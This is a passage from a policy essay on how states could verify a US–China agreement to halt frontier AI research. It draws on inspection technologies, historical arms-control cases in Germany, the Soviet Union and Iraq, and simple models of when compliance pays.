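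*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. A device would compute a hash of everything that passes through and send only the hashes to inspectors, while the laboratory would keep the original data. Inspectors could later choose some hashes at random and require the laboratory to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would check the data without showing it to anyone. The chance of finding a false record grows with the number of records checked.

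If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96 per cent chance of catching the laboratory, however much data it handles in total. If one in a million is false, the chance falls to 0.3 per cent. The check is therefore more likely to catch a stolen model, which fills a great many records, than a new research idea, which may fit in one. Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months.

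A third approach lets both sides load secrets onto the same computer without revealing them to each other. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety questions that the testers wanted to keep from Google. They used a secure enclave, a protected environment whose hardware encrypts everything in memory. Both sides first checked a signed fingerprint of the software inside. Google then loaded its model, the testers loaded their questions, and the enclave released only summary scores.

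A treaty body could adapt this to code review. The laboratory would load its training code, and the inspectors would load their tests for new methods, which they would want kept secret so that nobody could write code to evade them. But both sides would have to trust that the chip's manufacturer and the computer's owner were not working together. In this pilot, Google owned both the computer and the model, and the main chips came from Nvidia. China would have good reason to worry about a similar arrangement in the United States. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates enclaves as needing further research before inspectors could rely on them for AI chips, and notes that the available versions did not yet protect work spread across several chips.

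The reviewer inside a laboratory could be an AI model. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposes a model that processes both sides' secrets, retains nothing afterwards and can give only answers that both sides have approved in advance, such as one of two words. Inspectors might still learn a lot about a training method by asking a thousand yes-or-no questions, so an agreement would have to limit the questions as well as the answers.

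Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine sensors, chip features and human sources into several largely independent checks. But they designed their system for work that uses thousands of chips for months, and many published discoveries needed fewer than eight chips.

### One inspection from declaration to report

A hypothetical company has 10,000 H100s at one site. It may serve two models it trained before the agreement, but it may not improve them.

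The company first declares its chips, the kinds of jobs they run, the hashes of both models and the names of staff who used to do research. Five employees from different divisions then sign a statement that no prohibited research is under way or planned. Scher takes this idea from an American law that requires company heads to certify their accounts personally, with criminal penalties for false statements. Signing gives each of these employees a reason to ask questions, though a determined liar would still sign.

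Inspectors then record the current the chips draw during permitted work. They install the software themselves from the declared copy, so the company can't include training in the recorded work. Two auditors move into offices in the building.

One night, 64 neighbouring chips depart from the recorded pattern for three hours. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would have performed about 2.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. That is far below the draft's monitoring threshold, but about seven times the computation used in all the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer.

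The company logged the job as a "load test", a check of how many requests the system can handle. An auditor asks the company to run the logged job again in a secure room. During the rerun, the current looks like ordinary serving and does not match the night's recording. Meanwhile, the automated reviewer reports that a file in the code ledger contains a training program whose method was public before the agreement.

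The inspectors interview two engineers separately. Both say that a model had been giving hospitals wrong unit conversions and that they had trained it on corrected examples. Their manager had logged the job as a load test to avoid waiting for approval. The files and the chip records support this account.

The inspectors' report describes an unauthorised training job, its approximate size, the false log entry and the absence of any new method. It leaves out the code, the customers' requests and the engineers' names. The company can correct factual errors, a safeguard Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits. The report then goes to the Research Controls division, which includes it in a summary for the Executive Council. The company's own government decides on a penalty, and the altered model stays sealed until officials approve it.

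This inspection succeeded because the engineers changed the model's parameters. If they had instead looked for a better way to make the model check its own answers, the chips would have drawn current much as they do when serving customers. Only the code review, the use monitoring or a colleague's report would have been likely to reveal the research.

### What inspection costs

Companies would risk exposing their **trade secrets**. The draft requires reports on research checks to keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible, but the technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. A company could therefore be sure that a rival government wouldn't get its information only if inspectors never collected it. IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, but these would not deter an auditor whose own government wanted the information.

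Such a leak would hurt the agreement as well as the company. A Chinese auditor who learned how an American laboratory trains its models, or an American who learned the same in China, would take home the kind of knowledge the research limits are meant to hold back. This is a strong reason to let machines do most of the reading while human auditors concentrate on staff, schedules and chip records.

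**Military secrets** are harder to accommodate. The draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably oppose the agreement without these exceptions, but a government that wanted to cheat would choose one of those sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from military installations and other computing, so that inspectors can watch the AI closely without seeing anything else. This would help more with new buildings than with existing ones.

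The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles avoided a similar dispute by keeping inspectors outside. For 13 years, they could watch the gates of certain former missile factories, weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and sometimes X-ray them. The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose would check data in a similar way. Checks at the gate can stop a missile, and perhaps a stolen model, but they can't stop an engineer from leaving with a new training method in mind.

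**Surveillance of scientists** could become much more intrusive than these building checks. Scher's catalogue includes software that records researchers' activity on their work computers, and secure rooms where phones are banned. People in classified jobs already accept such conditions, but most university researchers never agreed to them, and courts may require proof that milder measures would fail. Tracking people's employment is less intrusive and can be paired with benefits for them. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept track of former Soviet weapons scientists largely by giving them paid civilian work.

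**Misuse by governments** is the most serious drawback, and use monitoring carries the greatest risk of it. With a small change, a filter that searches private conversations for AI research could search them for political dissent. Scher warns of repression and the suppression of legitimate research, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This requirement would restrain a foreign inspector better than it would restrain a government reading its own citizens' requests.

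Interviews, signed statements and a few resident auditors would do much less harm and could begin within months. Code and training review could follow once both sides trusted the software. Monitoring of use should cover only the models and customers with enough computing power to do serious research, at least until someone can show that the filter searches only for such research. This would leave small users unmonitored, and more of them will be able to do such research as models improve.

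## What happened when states were forbidden weapons research

Most of the checks proposed for AI laboratories are untested, but governments have tried to enforce bans on weapons research before. Allied officers did so in occupied Germany after 1945, and United Nations inspectors did so in Iraq after 1991. The Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 that banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

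### Germany under Law No. 25

In April 1946, the commanders of the four Allied occupation zones in Germany signed the Allied Control Council's *Law No. 25 Control of Scientific Research* (1946). The law banned applied research on anything wholly or mainly military, and on listed subjects including nuclear physics, aerodynamics, rockets, jet engines, ships and electronic methods of coding. The ban on coding research was probably the closest the law came to banning research on algorithms. Work on radio, ball bearings, synthetic rubber and several other subjects required written permission from the Council.

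Fundamental research, the search for new knowledge, was less restricted. A physicist could study a non-military question unless the work needed an installation so large or unusual that it would also help military research. That condition limited equipment rather than ideas, as a compute limit does.

Only authorised laboratories could do research. Every four months, each had to report the problems it was studying, their possible uses, the money spent and the person in charge. The Allied Control Council also made laboratories register their technical staff and give notice of some projects before starting them. Violators faced prison, hard labour or, in serious cases, death.

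The CIA's *Research Establishments* (1951), a catalogue of the reports that laboratories in the American zone filed for 1946 to 1948, runs to nearly 500 pages. The Berlin entries include research on nail preparations, oil from cherry stones and rigor mortis in fish. Anyone looking for forbidden work had to find it among hundreds of projects like these.

Each commander enforced the law in his own zone. *Pushed into Pragmatism* (Hall, 2019) describes several overlapping British bodies, including an intelligence branch that gathered information on all research and a Research Branch that also tried to stop scientists from leaving for the Soviet Union. The western powers did not set up a joint inspectorate, the Military Security Board, until December 1948. Its inspectors could arrive without notice, but the board could only report and recommend. Its American commissioner, James Hodges, wrote in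 the Office of Military Government for Germany's *Information Bulletin* (1949) that its designers had studied how Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles. That treaty was so detailed that Germans inferred that anything it did not forbid was allowed.

Many scientists turned to harmless problems. The German Aerospace Center's *Resourceful post-World War II research under Allied control* describes how the former head of an aviation institute studied ways to clean seeds with wind and blow grain through pipes. Aerodynamicists in Göttingen worked on sorting peas, and specialists in ice on aircraft wings developed a way to freeze food quickly. The British encouraged this work.

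Harmless work can preserve the skills needed for weapons research. After the First World War, the Allies banned German aviation research until 1922, according to DLR's *Aerodynamic research under the restrictions of the Treaty of Versailles*. The Aerodynamics Research Institute in Göttingen then preserved and even advanced its knowledge through civil aviation, vehicle design and wind power. DLR's *Military and civil aviation research at the Aerodynamics Research Institute in Göttingen* adds that the Nazi government's later expansion of aviation research built on this continuity.

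Law No. 25 also had a large gap, because it controlled laboratories but not scientists who had no laboratory. In July 1946 a British board warned that unemployed experts would easily find work with the Russians. Hall recounts that officials considered imprisoning the most valuable ones permanently, but decided this was impractical. They did hold some specialists and their families in a "transit hotel", which made some of them more willing to work for the Soviet Union.

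Much of the research that the law ended in Germany continued elsewhere. The powers that had signed the law wanted the knowledge for themselves. The Soviet Union kept German rocket engineers at work in its occupation zone until October 1946, then moved more than 2,000 specialists east in a single operation. The United States recruited more than 1,500 specialists over the following years. Kurt Tank, a leading aircraft designer, went to Argentina and built a jet fighter that flew in 1950.

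British officials soon worried more about the Soviet Union than about German rearmament, and by December 1946 the Research Branch wanted to encourage peaceful science as much as possible. When West Germany gained its own government in 1949, the occupation terms printed in the Federal Register (1949) still reserved powers over disarmament and related research to the Allies. *Peaceful atoms in agriculture and food* (Zachmann, 2015) shows that some work with isotopes and radiation resumed under Allied control. But the ban on fission research lasted until 1955. According to the American Institute of Physics, Werner Heisenberg argued tirelessly against it, and the Western Allies lifted the remaining restrictions when West Germany became sovereign. The country's first large research centres, built around nuclear reactors, date from the period that followed, according to Ritter's *Big Science in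 Germany Past and Present*.

No secret German weapons programme from these years has come to light. But poverty, foreign troops and the loss of so many experts would have prevented most such work anyway, so it is hard to say how much the law achieved.

### The Soviet programme behind civilian institutes

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975, with the Soviet Union as one of its three depositary governments. The treaty provides no inspectors. A state that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

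Around 1973 the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products. Its institutes did some real civilian work, which explained their fermenters, microbiologists and stocks of dangerous microbes. They also developed weapons for the military, including strains of plague and anthrax that resisted antibiotics. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy director, later said the whole Soviet biological weapons programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak, roughly half in Biopreparat. He also said it had hundreds of tonnes of anthrax formulation available for war.

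The clearest physical evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the laboratory, but some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and no outsider could investigate. Matthew Meselson and colleagues settled the question only in 1994, when they showed that most victims had been living or working, on the same day, in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

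Even with this clue, Western governments badly underestimated the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain during a visit to Paris in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect. Pasechnik directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, so he could explain that the civilian network was a cover and how its parts fitted together, which satellites could not show.

Britain and the United States first raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where they saw aerosol test chambers and production equipment ill-suited to making vaccines. Their hosts insisted the work was defensive. Alibek had helped prepare the sites to mislead the visitors. He has said he believed the United States was cheating too, until he visited former American weapons sites that December and found them abandoned or converted.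 He left for the United States in 1992 and described the programme as one of its former senior officials.

Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged violations of the Biological Weapons Convention in early 1992 and ordered the programme to end. Russia then told the United Nations that the Soviet Union and Russia had run offensive biological weapons research from 1946 until March 1992. Under an agreement with Britain and the United States, Russia let foreign experts visit some civilian sites but never opened its main military biological laboratories to them. In recent reports the US State Department has assessed that Russia still has an offensive programme. Yeltsin's admission, two senior defectors and several visits did not establish that the work had stopped.

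### What Iraq hid after 1991

Iraq kept its government after losing the Gulf War. Security Council Resolution 687, which ended the war in April 1991, required Iraq to give up chemical and biological weapons, missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and any nuclear weapons programme. The resolution also covered "all research, development, support and manufacturing facilities" for these weapons. A special commission, UNSCOM, inspected the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the IAEA inspected the nuclear programme. The Security Council would ease an embargo on Iraqi oil only if Iraq complied.

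Iraq at first denied having a nuclear weapons programme. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying away calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium, while Iraqi guards fired into the air. The IAEA had inspected Iraq regularly before the Gulf War without discovering this work, because it visited only declared sites. In September another team found documents on bomb design in a Baghdad office building. When the inspectors refused to hand the papers back, Iraqi officials kept them in the car park for four days. The documents revealed research that the team could not have inferred from uranium alone.

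The biological programme stayed hidden for longer. Iraq admitted some military research but denied making weapons. UNSCOM asked foreign suppliers what they had sold Iraq and learned of about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraq could not account for 17 tonnes. It claimed that hospitals had ordered the medium for diagnosis, but they used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the missing amount would have lasted them at least 85 years. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin.

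Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Fearing what he would reveal, Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and led inspectors to boxes of weapons documents at a chicken farm. It also admitted a rushed attempt in 1990 to build a single nuclear bomb. One of its main biological weapons plants, Al Hakam, had been operating under UNSCOM's observation as a supposed animal feed factory. Inspectors had it demolished in 1996.

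Import records forced Iraq to make its main admission about the biological programme before Kamel defected. His defection, which people often credit with exposing the programme, revealed how much Iraq was still holding back.

### The programmes that were no longer there

Kamel also told the inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons. This was largely true. In the summer of 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed most of what it had not declared, and it kept few usable records. So it could not prove what had happened to the weapons, and its earlier lies gave others reason to doubt it.

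Inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and stayed away for almost four years. In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Two of its main pieces of evidence were wrong:

- Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for machines that enrich uranium, while specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely for ordinary rockets. The specialists were right.
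- An Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, described mobile factories for biological weapons. German intelligence questioned him and passed on reports, on which American analysts relied. He admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

American officials also cited Kamel's defection as proof that Iraq hid weapons from inspectors, without mentioning that he had said the weapons were gone.

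Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections. They found that one type of missile exceeded the permitted range and began destroying the stock. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director, told the Security Council that the agency had found no plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later.

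The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country, reported in September 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and given up its biological weapons programme by about 1996. Saddam Hussein had hoped to resume some work once sanctions ended, but Iraq's ability to build a nuclear weapon had steadily decayed. An American presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons. The agencies erred partly because they had underestimated Iraq before 1991 and did not want to repeat that mistake.

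### Comparing the cases

The table splits Iraq in two because outsiders made opposite errors there.

| Case | State | Physical traces | Access | Source of discovery | Delay | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1946–1955 | Defeated and occupied | Wind tunnels, reactors, test stands | Full, but divided among four powers | No secret programme known | None known | None known, though experts left |
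| Soviet Union, 1975–1992 | Sovereign | Fermenters, test chambers, an anthrax outbreak | None before 1991, then limited | Pasechnik, then Alibek | Over 14 years to the first defection, 17 to the admission | Missed programme |
| Iraq, biological work, 1991–1995 | Defeated, but self-governing | Imported growth medium, fermenters | Wide, but obstructed | Import records, then Kamel's defection | About 4 years | Missed programme |
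| Iraq, 2002–2003 | Self-governing, under sanctions | Aluminium tubes, gaps in old records | None for 4 years, then wide | Search after the invasion | About 2 years to correct the estimate | False alarm |

Such a table can include only programmes that somebody discovered, so it does not show that large secret programmes generally come to light within about 15 years. Suppose that many states started secret programmes 15 years ago, and that each programme has a 5 per cent chance of exposure every year, which makes the true average delay 20 years. Today, 46 per cent of the programmes would still be secret (0.95<sup>15</sup>), and the average delay among the others would be only about seven years. A historian who studied only the exposed programmes would therefore underestimate the average delay by a factor of almost three.

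Discovery also depended on unusual events. Soviet scientists talked when their country was collapsing, and Iraq's programme was exposed after it lost a war. A small programme with loyal staff in a stable country might never be discovered, and nobody knows how many of these there have been.

### What carries over to AI research

The Soviet case is the closest match for an agreement between the United States and China. Both countries are sovereign and have nuclear weapons, so no foreign army will search their laboratories, and either could keep inspectors away from military sites as Russia did. AI companies also provide better cover than vaccine institutes, because their ordinary products need the same chips, staff and software as forbidden research.

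Inspectors could check those companies much as they checked Iraq's growth medium, by comparing the computing time that declared chips could have supplied with the time that the records account for. A site with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If its records account for only 80 million, the missing 7.6 million could supply about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at 40 per cent of peak speed, roughly 11 times the MIRI draft's limit on a training run. Idle chips could explain part of the gap, so it would justify further questions but would not prove a violation. The check would also miss experiments as small as those behind the transformer.

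Having inspectors witness destruction would only partly work for AI. A state that scraps chips or closes a laboratory should do so in front of inspectors, since Iraq could not later prove what it had destroyed in secret. Inspectors can confirm that a bomb has been cut up, but when they watch a company delete a model, they cannot be sure that no copy exists. Stored code and model weights also will not decay as Iraq's nuclear capability did, although teams can lose the skill to use them.

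An AI research ban would put some of the world's most sought-after researchers out of work, and countries outside the agreement would try to hire them, just as the Allies competed for German engineers. Paid civilian work, like that offered to former Soviet weapons scientists, would reduce that risk. It is probably the better choice, even though it would also preserve the skills needed for the banned research, as civilian projects did in Göttingen after the First World War.

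Physical traces would help least in detecting secret algorithmic research. A new training method cannot escape from a laboratory and kill people downwind, and developing it requires no machine as conspicuous as a calutron. Delays in detection would also matter more. If a secret programme improved its methods only half as fast as the whole field has, on a logarithmic scale, it would still improve them ninefold in the four years that Iraq's biological programme stayed hidden. If an agreement relied mainly on defectors, other states could therefore learn of a violation too late to act on it.

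Defectors can also be wrong. Pasechnik and Alibek described the same programme from different positions, and visits and Russian admissions later supported much of what they said. Curveball's story had no comparable support. Kamel was a good source, but officials quoted him selectively. An AI agreement should therefore give all parties the full record of a defector's interview, with names removed where necessary, and let inspectors check the claims on site.

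By March 2003, inspectors had nearly established that Iraq had no active nuclear weapons program, but the governments that mattered most did not accept this. A state accused of secret AI research would face the same difficulty, because no inspection can prove that an idea does not exist. The parties would need to agree in advance which records, interviews and site visits would be enough to close a case.

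## Making the promise hold between rival states

The United States and China might each prefer stopping frontier research together to racing, but each might do better still by continuing in secret while the other stopped. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because both sides want the agreement but neither can be sure the other will keep it. Inspections change what a government can expect to gain from cheating.

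### When compliance pays

A simple model shows how good the inspections need to be. Let G be what a state gains from cheating that nobody detects, P what it loses if others catch it, and d the chance that they do. If compliance counts as zero, cheating is worth on average

(1 − d) × G − d × P

Compliance pays when this is negative, which means that

d > G / (G + P)

If a state's gain from undetected cheating (G) is 4 and its penalty when caught (P) is 1, the chance of detection must exceed 80 per cent to deter it. Raising P to 4 lowers that threshold to 50 per cent. Harsher penalties can therefore make up for weaker inspections, which matters because inspectors are unlikely to find four out of five small research teams.

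The model leaves out time. Suppose inspectors have a 20 per cent chance each year of finding a secret programme, and the programme needs two years to succeed. The chance of catching it in time is only 36 per cent, so with G at 4, the penalty would have to exceed 7.1.

It also leaves out false accusations. If a state that complies still has a chance f of being punished, the condition becomes

d > (G + f × P) / (G + P)

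With G and P both at 4 and f at 10 per cent, the required chance of detection rises from 50 to 55 per cent. A government has little reason to comply if it expects to be punished whether or not it does.

Other states might also be unable to impose the penalty. A state that had secretly built much more capable AI might be able to ignore sanctions. If the penalty is only that the other side resumes its own research, that side would start from behind, and its researchers would already have moved to other jobs.

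G depends partly on how dangerous a government thinks the research is. Suppose it values a secret success at 10 and a disaster caused by the new system at −90. A 10 per cent chance of disaster would then cancel the whole gain. In September 2026 a leading safety researcher at Anthropic gave the same chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). President Trump has called the threat a "hoax", as KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports. A leader who accepted the researcher's figure would need far less policing than one who thought the danger imaginary. Shared evidence about the risk could therefore improve compliance as much as extra inspectors would.

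Finally, the model assumes each state is a single decision-maker with accurate beliefs. In practice, a government may cheat to protect itself because it suspects its rival is already cheating, or an agency may cheat without telling the country's leaders.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Better detection usually requires more access, but that access can threaten the security of the state being monitored. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. For some weapons, any monitoring that reveals enough to show that a state is complying also reveals enough to threaten its security.

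Suppose two rivals each need at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting violations, and the agreement is worth 3 to each of them. Interviews alone would catch 30 per cent of violations and expose secrets worth 1. Full access to code would catch 60 per cent but expose secrets worth 5. Interviews catch too few violations, and full access exposes secrets worth more than the agreement, so the rivals can't reach a deal even though both want one. An automated reviewer that caught 60 per cent while exposing secrets worth only 2 would make a deal possible.

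Coe and Vaynman test their theory on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. In Iraq, the information that would have satisfied inspectors could also have helped the United States attack the government. The government had reason to fear this, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. By contrast, the first Soviet-American limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, covered launchers that satellites could count without anyone entering a base.

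This problem is harder for AI research because a rival that reads a new training method can use it, whereas a rival that learns where a missile is can aim at it but not copy it. A halt would also make existing secrets more valuable. Better methods would no longer soon replace old ones, so a leaked method could remain among the best in the world for years. The country with the better methods would therefore have more to lose from inspections than its rival.

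In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why some technologies are harder to limit by agreement than others. They ask how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is built into a country's armed forces and economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors need intrusive access to find violations, and that access exposes many unrelated secrets if the technology is widespread. Vaynman and Volpe compared modern weapons technologies and found that agreements were hardest to reach where both problems occurred.

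Algorithmic research has both problems, since permitted and prohibited experiments look alike and the companies that run them also serve banks, hospitals and armed forces. Governments could ease both for large training runs, which are easier to recognise than new ideas and could take place in separate buildings. Small experiments would still be hard to separate from the companies' other work, so the theory suggests that states will find it much easier to agree on limits for large runs than for research as a whole.

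### Binding companies, agencies and successors

A government also has to make its own people comply. Scher considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established companies that generally obey the law, and academics or small groups who may act on their convictions.

Companies are probably the easiest to control, because they depend on investors, customers and large numbers of chips. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company was holding back too. Neither decision binds competitors, and either company could reverse its decision next year. A law would remove companies' fear that competitors will take advantage of their restraint, but it would also have to cover foreign subsidiaries and partners.

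Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, reasoning that people and companies usually obey criminal laws, partly because they fear punishment, and that investors would avoid an illegal business. But Scher cites no comparable research ban to support the figure, and notes that it depends on how credible the enforcement is. The MIRI draft requires each state to ensure that it "prohibits and prevents" the research, without setting the penalties.

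Suppose effort falls to 10 per cent. If yearly progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, falls in proportion, the historical threefold yearly gain shrinks to about 1.12 times. It would then take about 42 years before a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP could match what 10<sup>24</sup> achieves today. If progress falls only with the square root of effort, the yearly gain is about 1.4 times and the wait is about 13 years.

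Universities and small groups are harder to watch, but they have fewer resources. Scher suggests sting operations, in which officials pose as the organisers of a secret project to catch researchers willing to join it or chip owners willing to rent to it. Police use similar methods against drug dealers. Using stings widely in universities could make scientists distrust one another and the authorities, so they suit cases where there is already some evidence.

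**Secret services** pose a different problem, because a government may not know everything its own agencies do. In 1973 James Schlesinger, the director of the CIA, ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. The replies filled nearly 700 pages and described break-ins, the opening of Americans' mail and surveillance of journalists. Scher cites the order as a precedent for leaders who want to show that they take compliance seriously. But the order worked because Schlesinger wanted the information. A similar order would do nothing about a programme that a country's leader had approved, which is the case a rival would fear most.

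**Future governments** may not want to keep the promise. An American treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, yet presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate again. Congress has tried to prevent this in one case, with a December 2023 law that bars a president from leaving NATO without a two-thirds Senate vote or an act of Congress. Congress could attach the same condition to an AI treaty, though no court has tested it. In China, the Communist Party can keep a policy for decades, but no independent court or opposition could object if its leaders secretly dropped it.

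Support for a limit could rise or fall quickly. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026 found that 55 per cent of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good. That month the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium because "we'll lose the race to China". In November the Democrats won the midterm elections. China would have little reason to make lasting sacrifices for an agreement that only one American party supported.

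### Chips in exchange for restraint

A halt that applied equally to everyone would preserve the American lead, so it would suit the United States better than China. Starting from this point, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026) that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. Under one such deal, both countries would ban recursive self-improvement, and the United States would give China better access to advanced chips for as long as the ban held. Without a deal, the United States would tighten its chip controls.

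In the model, access to chips raises P, because a state caught cheating would lose that access. How much China would give up for it depends on how well China can make its own chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates how many times more computing power the United States will have than Chinese firms in 2030.

| American policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
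|---|---|---|
| Access to American chips, rented through large American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls on sales, smuggling and rental | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese production grows slowly, the choice of American policy changes the gap more than threefold, so the threat is serious. If production grows quickly, the policy matters much less. The United States therefore has more to bargain with now than it may have in a few years. But even in the best of these cases, China would have only a third of the American total, so chips on this scale would not by themselves remove the complaint about being in second place.

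One objection to this exchange is that China could resume its research at any time, but the United States could not recall chips it had already shipped. The Carnegie Endowment noted in December 2025 that Trump seemed to have received nothing in return for allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, so the United States may already have given away part of what it could offer. Renting computing time to China would work better, because the owner could cut it off on the day inspectors confirmed a violation. China may not want to depend on rented computing for the same reason.

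China may not want the chips very much either. Its government has pushed companies towards domestic suppliers such as Huawei and attached conditions to the H200 imports it approved, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* cites reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity of orders" in November 2026. Companies may want American chips while their government, which would sign the treaty, prefers that they do without.

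Extra chips would also make cheating easier. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. If China bought 100,000 H200s and 1 per cent disappeared, the missing 1,000 could complete a training run at the MIRI draft's legal limit in about a month.

Many American supporters of chip controls would reject the exchange. According to Rhodium Group, they think the United States can safely slow down only if others slow China at the same time, and selling China chips would speed it up. Vagle (2026) replies in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who fear China would win if America slowed down misjudge what Beijing can do. Each side can cite evidence, since China is far behind in computing power but its best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best proprietary one. If Vagle is right, the United States would risk less by pausing and so could offer less for a deal.

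American policy has also changed too often to be a good guarantee. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres. The rule may have been justified, but a Chinese negotiator would conclude from it that access can end for reasons unrelated to compliance. A bargain would have to specify the grounds on which the United States could cut off supply and who decides whether those grounds exist.

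AI Frontiers suggests pegging the quality of exported chips to what China can already make, so that the American advantage stays roughly fixed. An agreement could adapt this by letting the permitted gap shrink a little after each year of verified restraint. Keeping the agreement would then give China a way out of second place, and the United States would never concede more than one year's narrowing in advance. American politicians who want to keep the lead would still have to accept a smaller one.

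### Steps, suspensions and exits

Paying in instalments is one case of a more general method, which is to divide the agreement into small steps. When states give up everything at once, the gain from cheating, G, is largest when inspections are least tested. Smaller steps keep G low. If cheating on the first step is worth only 1, and a state caught cheating would lose later benefits worth 4, complying is the better choice once the chance of detection exceeds 20 per cent. The parties could begin by giving notice of large training runs, then limit those runs, then limit automated research, and deal with smaller experiments last.

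However, states have the most to gain from cheating at the last step, when they have no later benefits left to lose. Delay also gives AI methods time to improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, three one-year steps would allow a 27-fold gain before the final limits took effect. States could reasonably freeze the largest training runs early, even with imperfect checks, and phase in limits on research more slowly.

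**Automatic suspension** would release one side from its limits if the other broke its own. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a version of this. If one of the parties complained, United Nations sanctions would return within 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not protect Iran when Britain, France and Germany used the procedure to restore sanctions in 2025. An AI agreement could use the same procedure so that neither the United States nor China could block the response to its own violation.

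If an alleged violation released every state from the agreement, a false alarm could end it. With a 5 per cent chance of such a false alarm each year, the agreement would have only a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years. A better rule would suspend only the limit allegedly broken, for perhaps 90 days, while inspectors investigated. If a state were accused of one illegal training run, its rival could carry out one comparable run, and the rest of the agreement would stay in force.

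The right to resume research is worth little to a state that no longer has the expertise to do it. When the United States ratified the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, it also promised its military that it would stay ready to resume them. Each party to an AI agreement could similarly keep a few licensed teams working on existing models under inspection. This would make the threat to resume more believable, but it would also give a head start to any party that cheated.

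Governments are more willing to sign a treaty that lets them withdraw, but that right also makes them less certain that others will stay. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, the ABM Treaty required six and the MIRI draft requires twelve. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb less than four years later, having begun the work while still a member. A state could likewise develop new training methods while a member and test them after withdrawing. Twelve months would give others time to respond, provided inspectors stayed for the whole period and watched the large data centres. Any chips supplied as a reward for restraint should remain under inspection after the state leaves.

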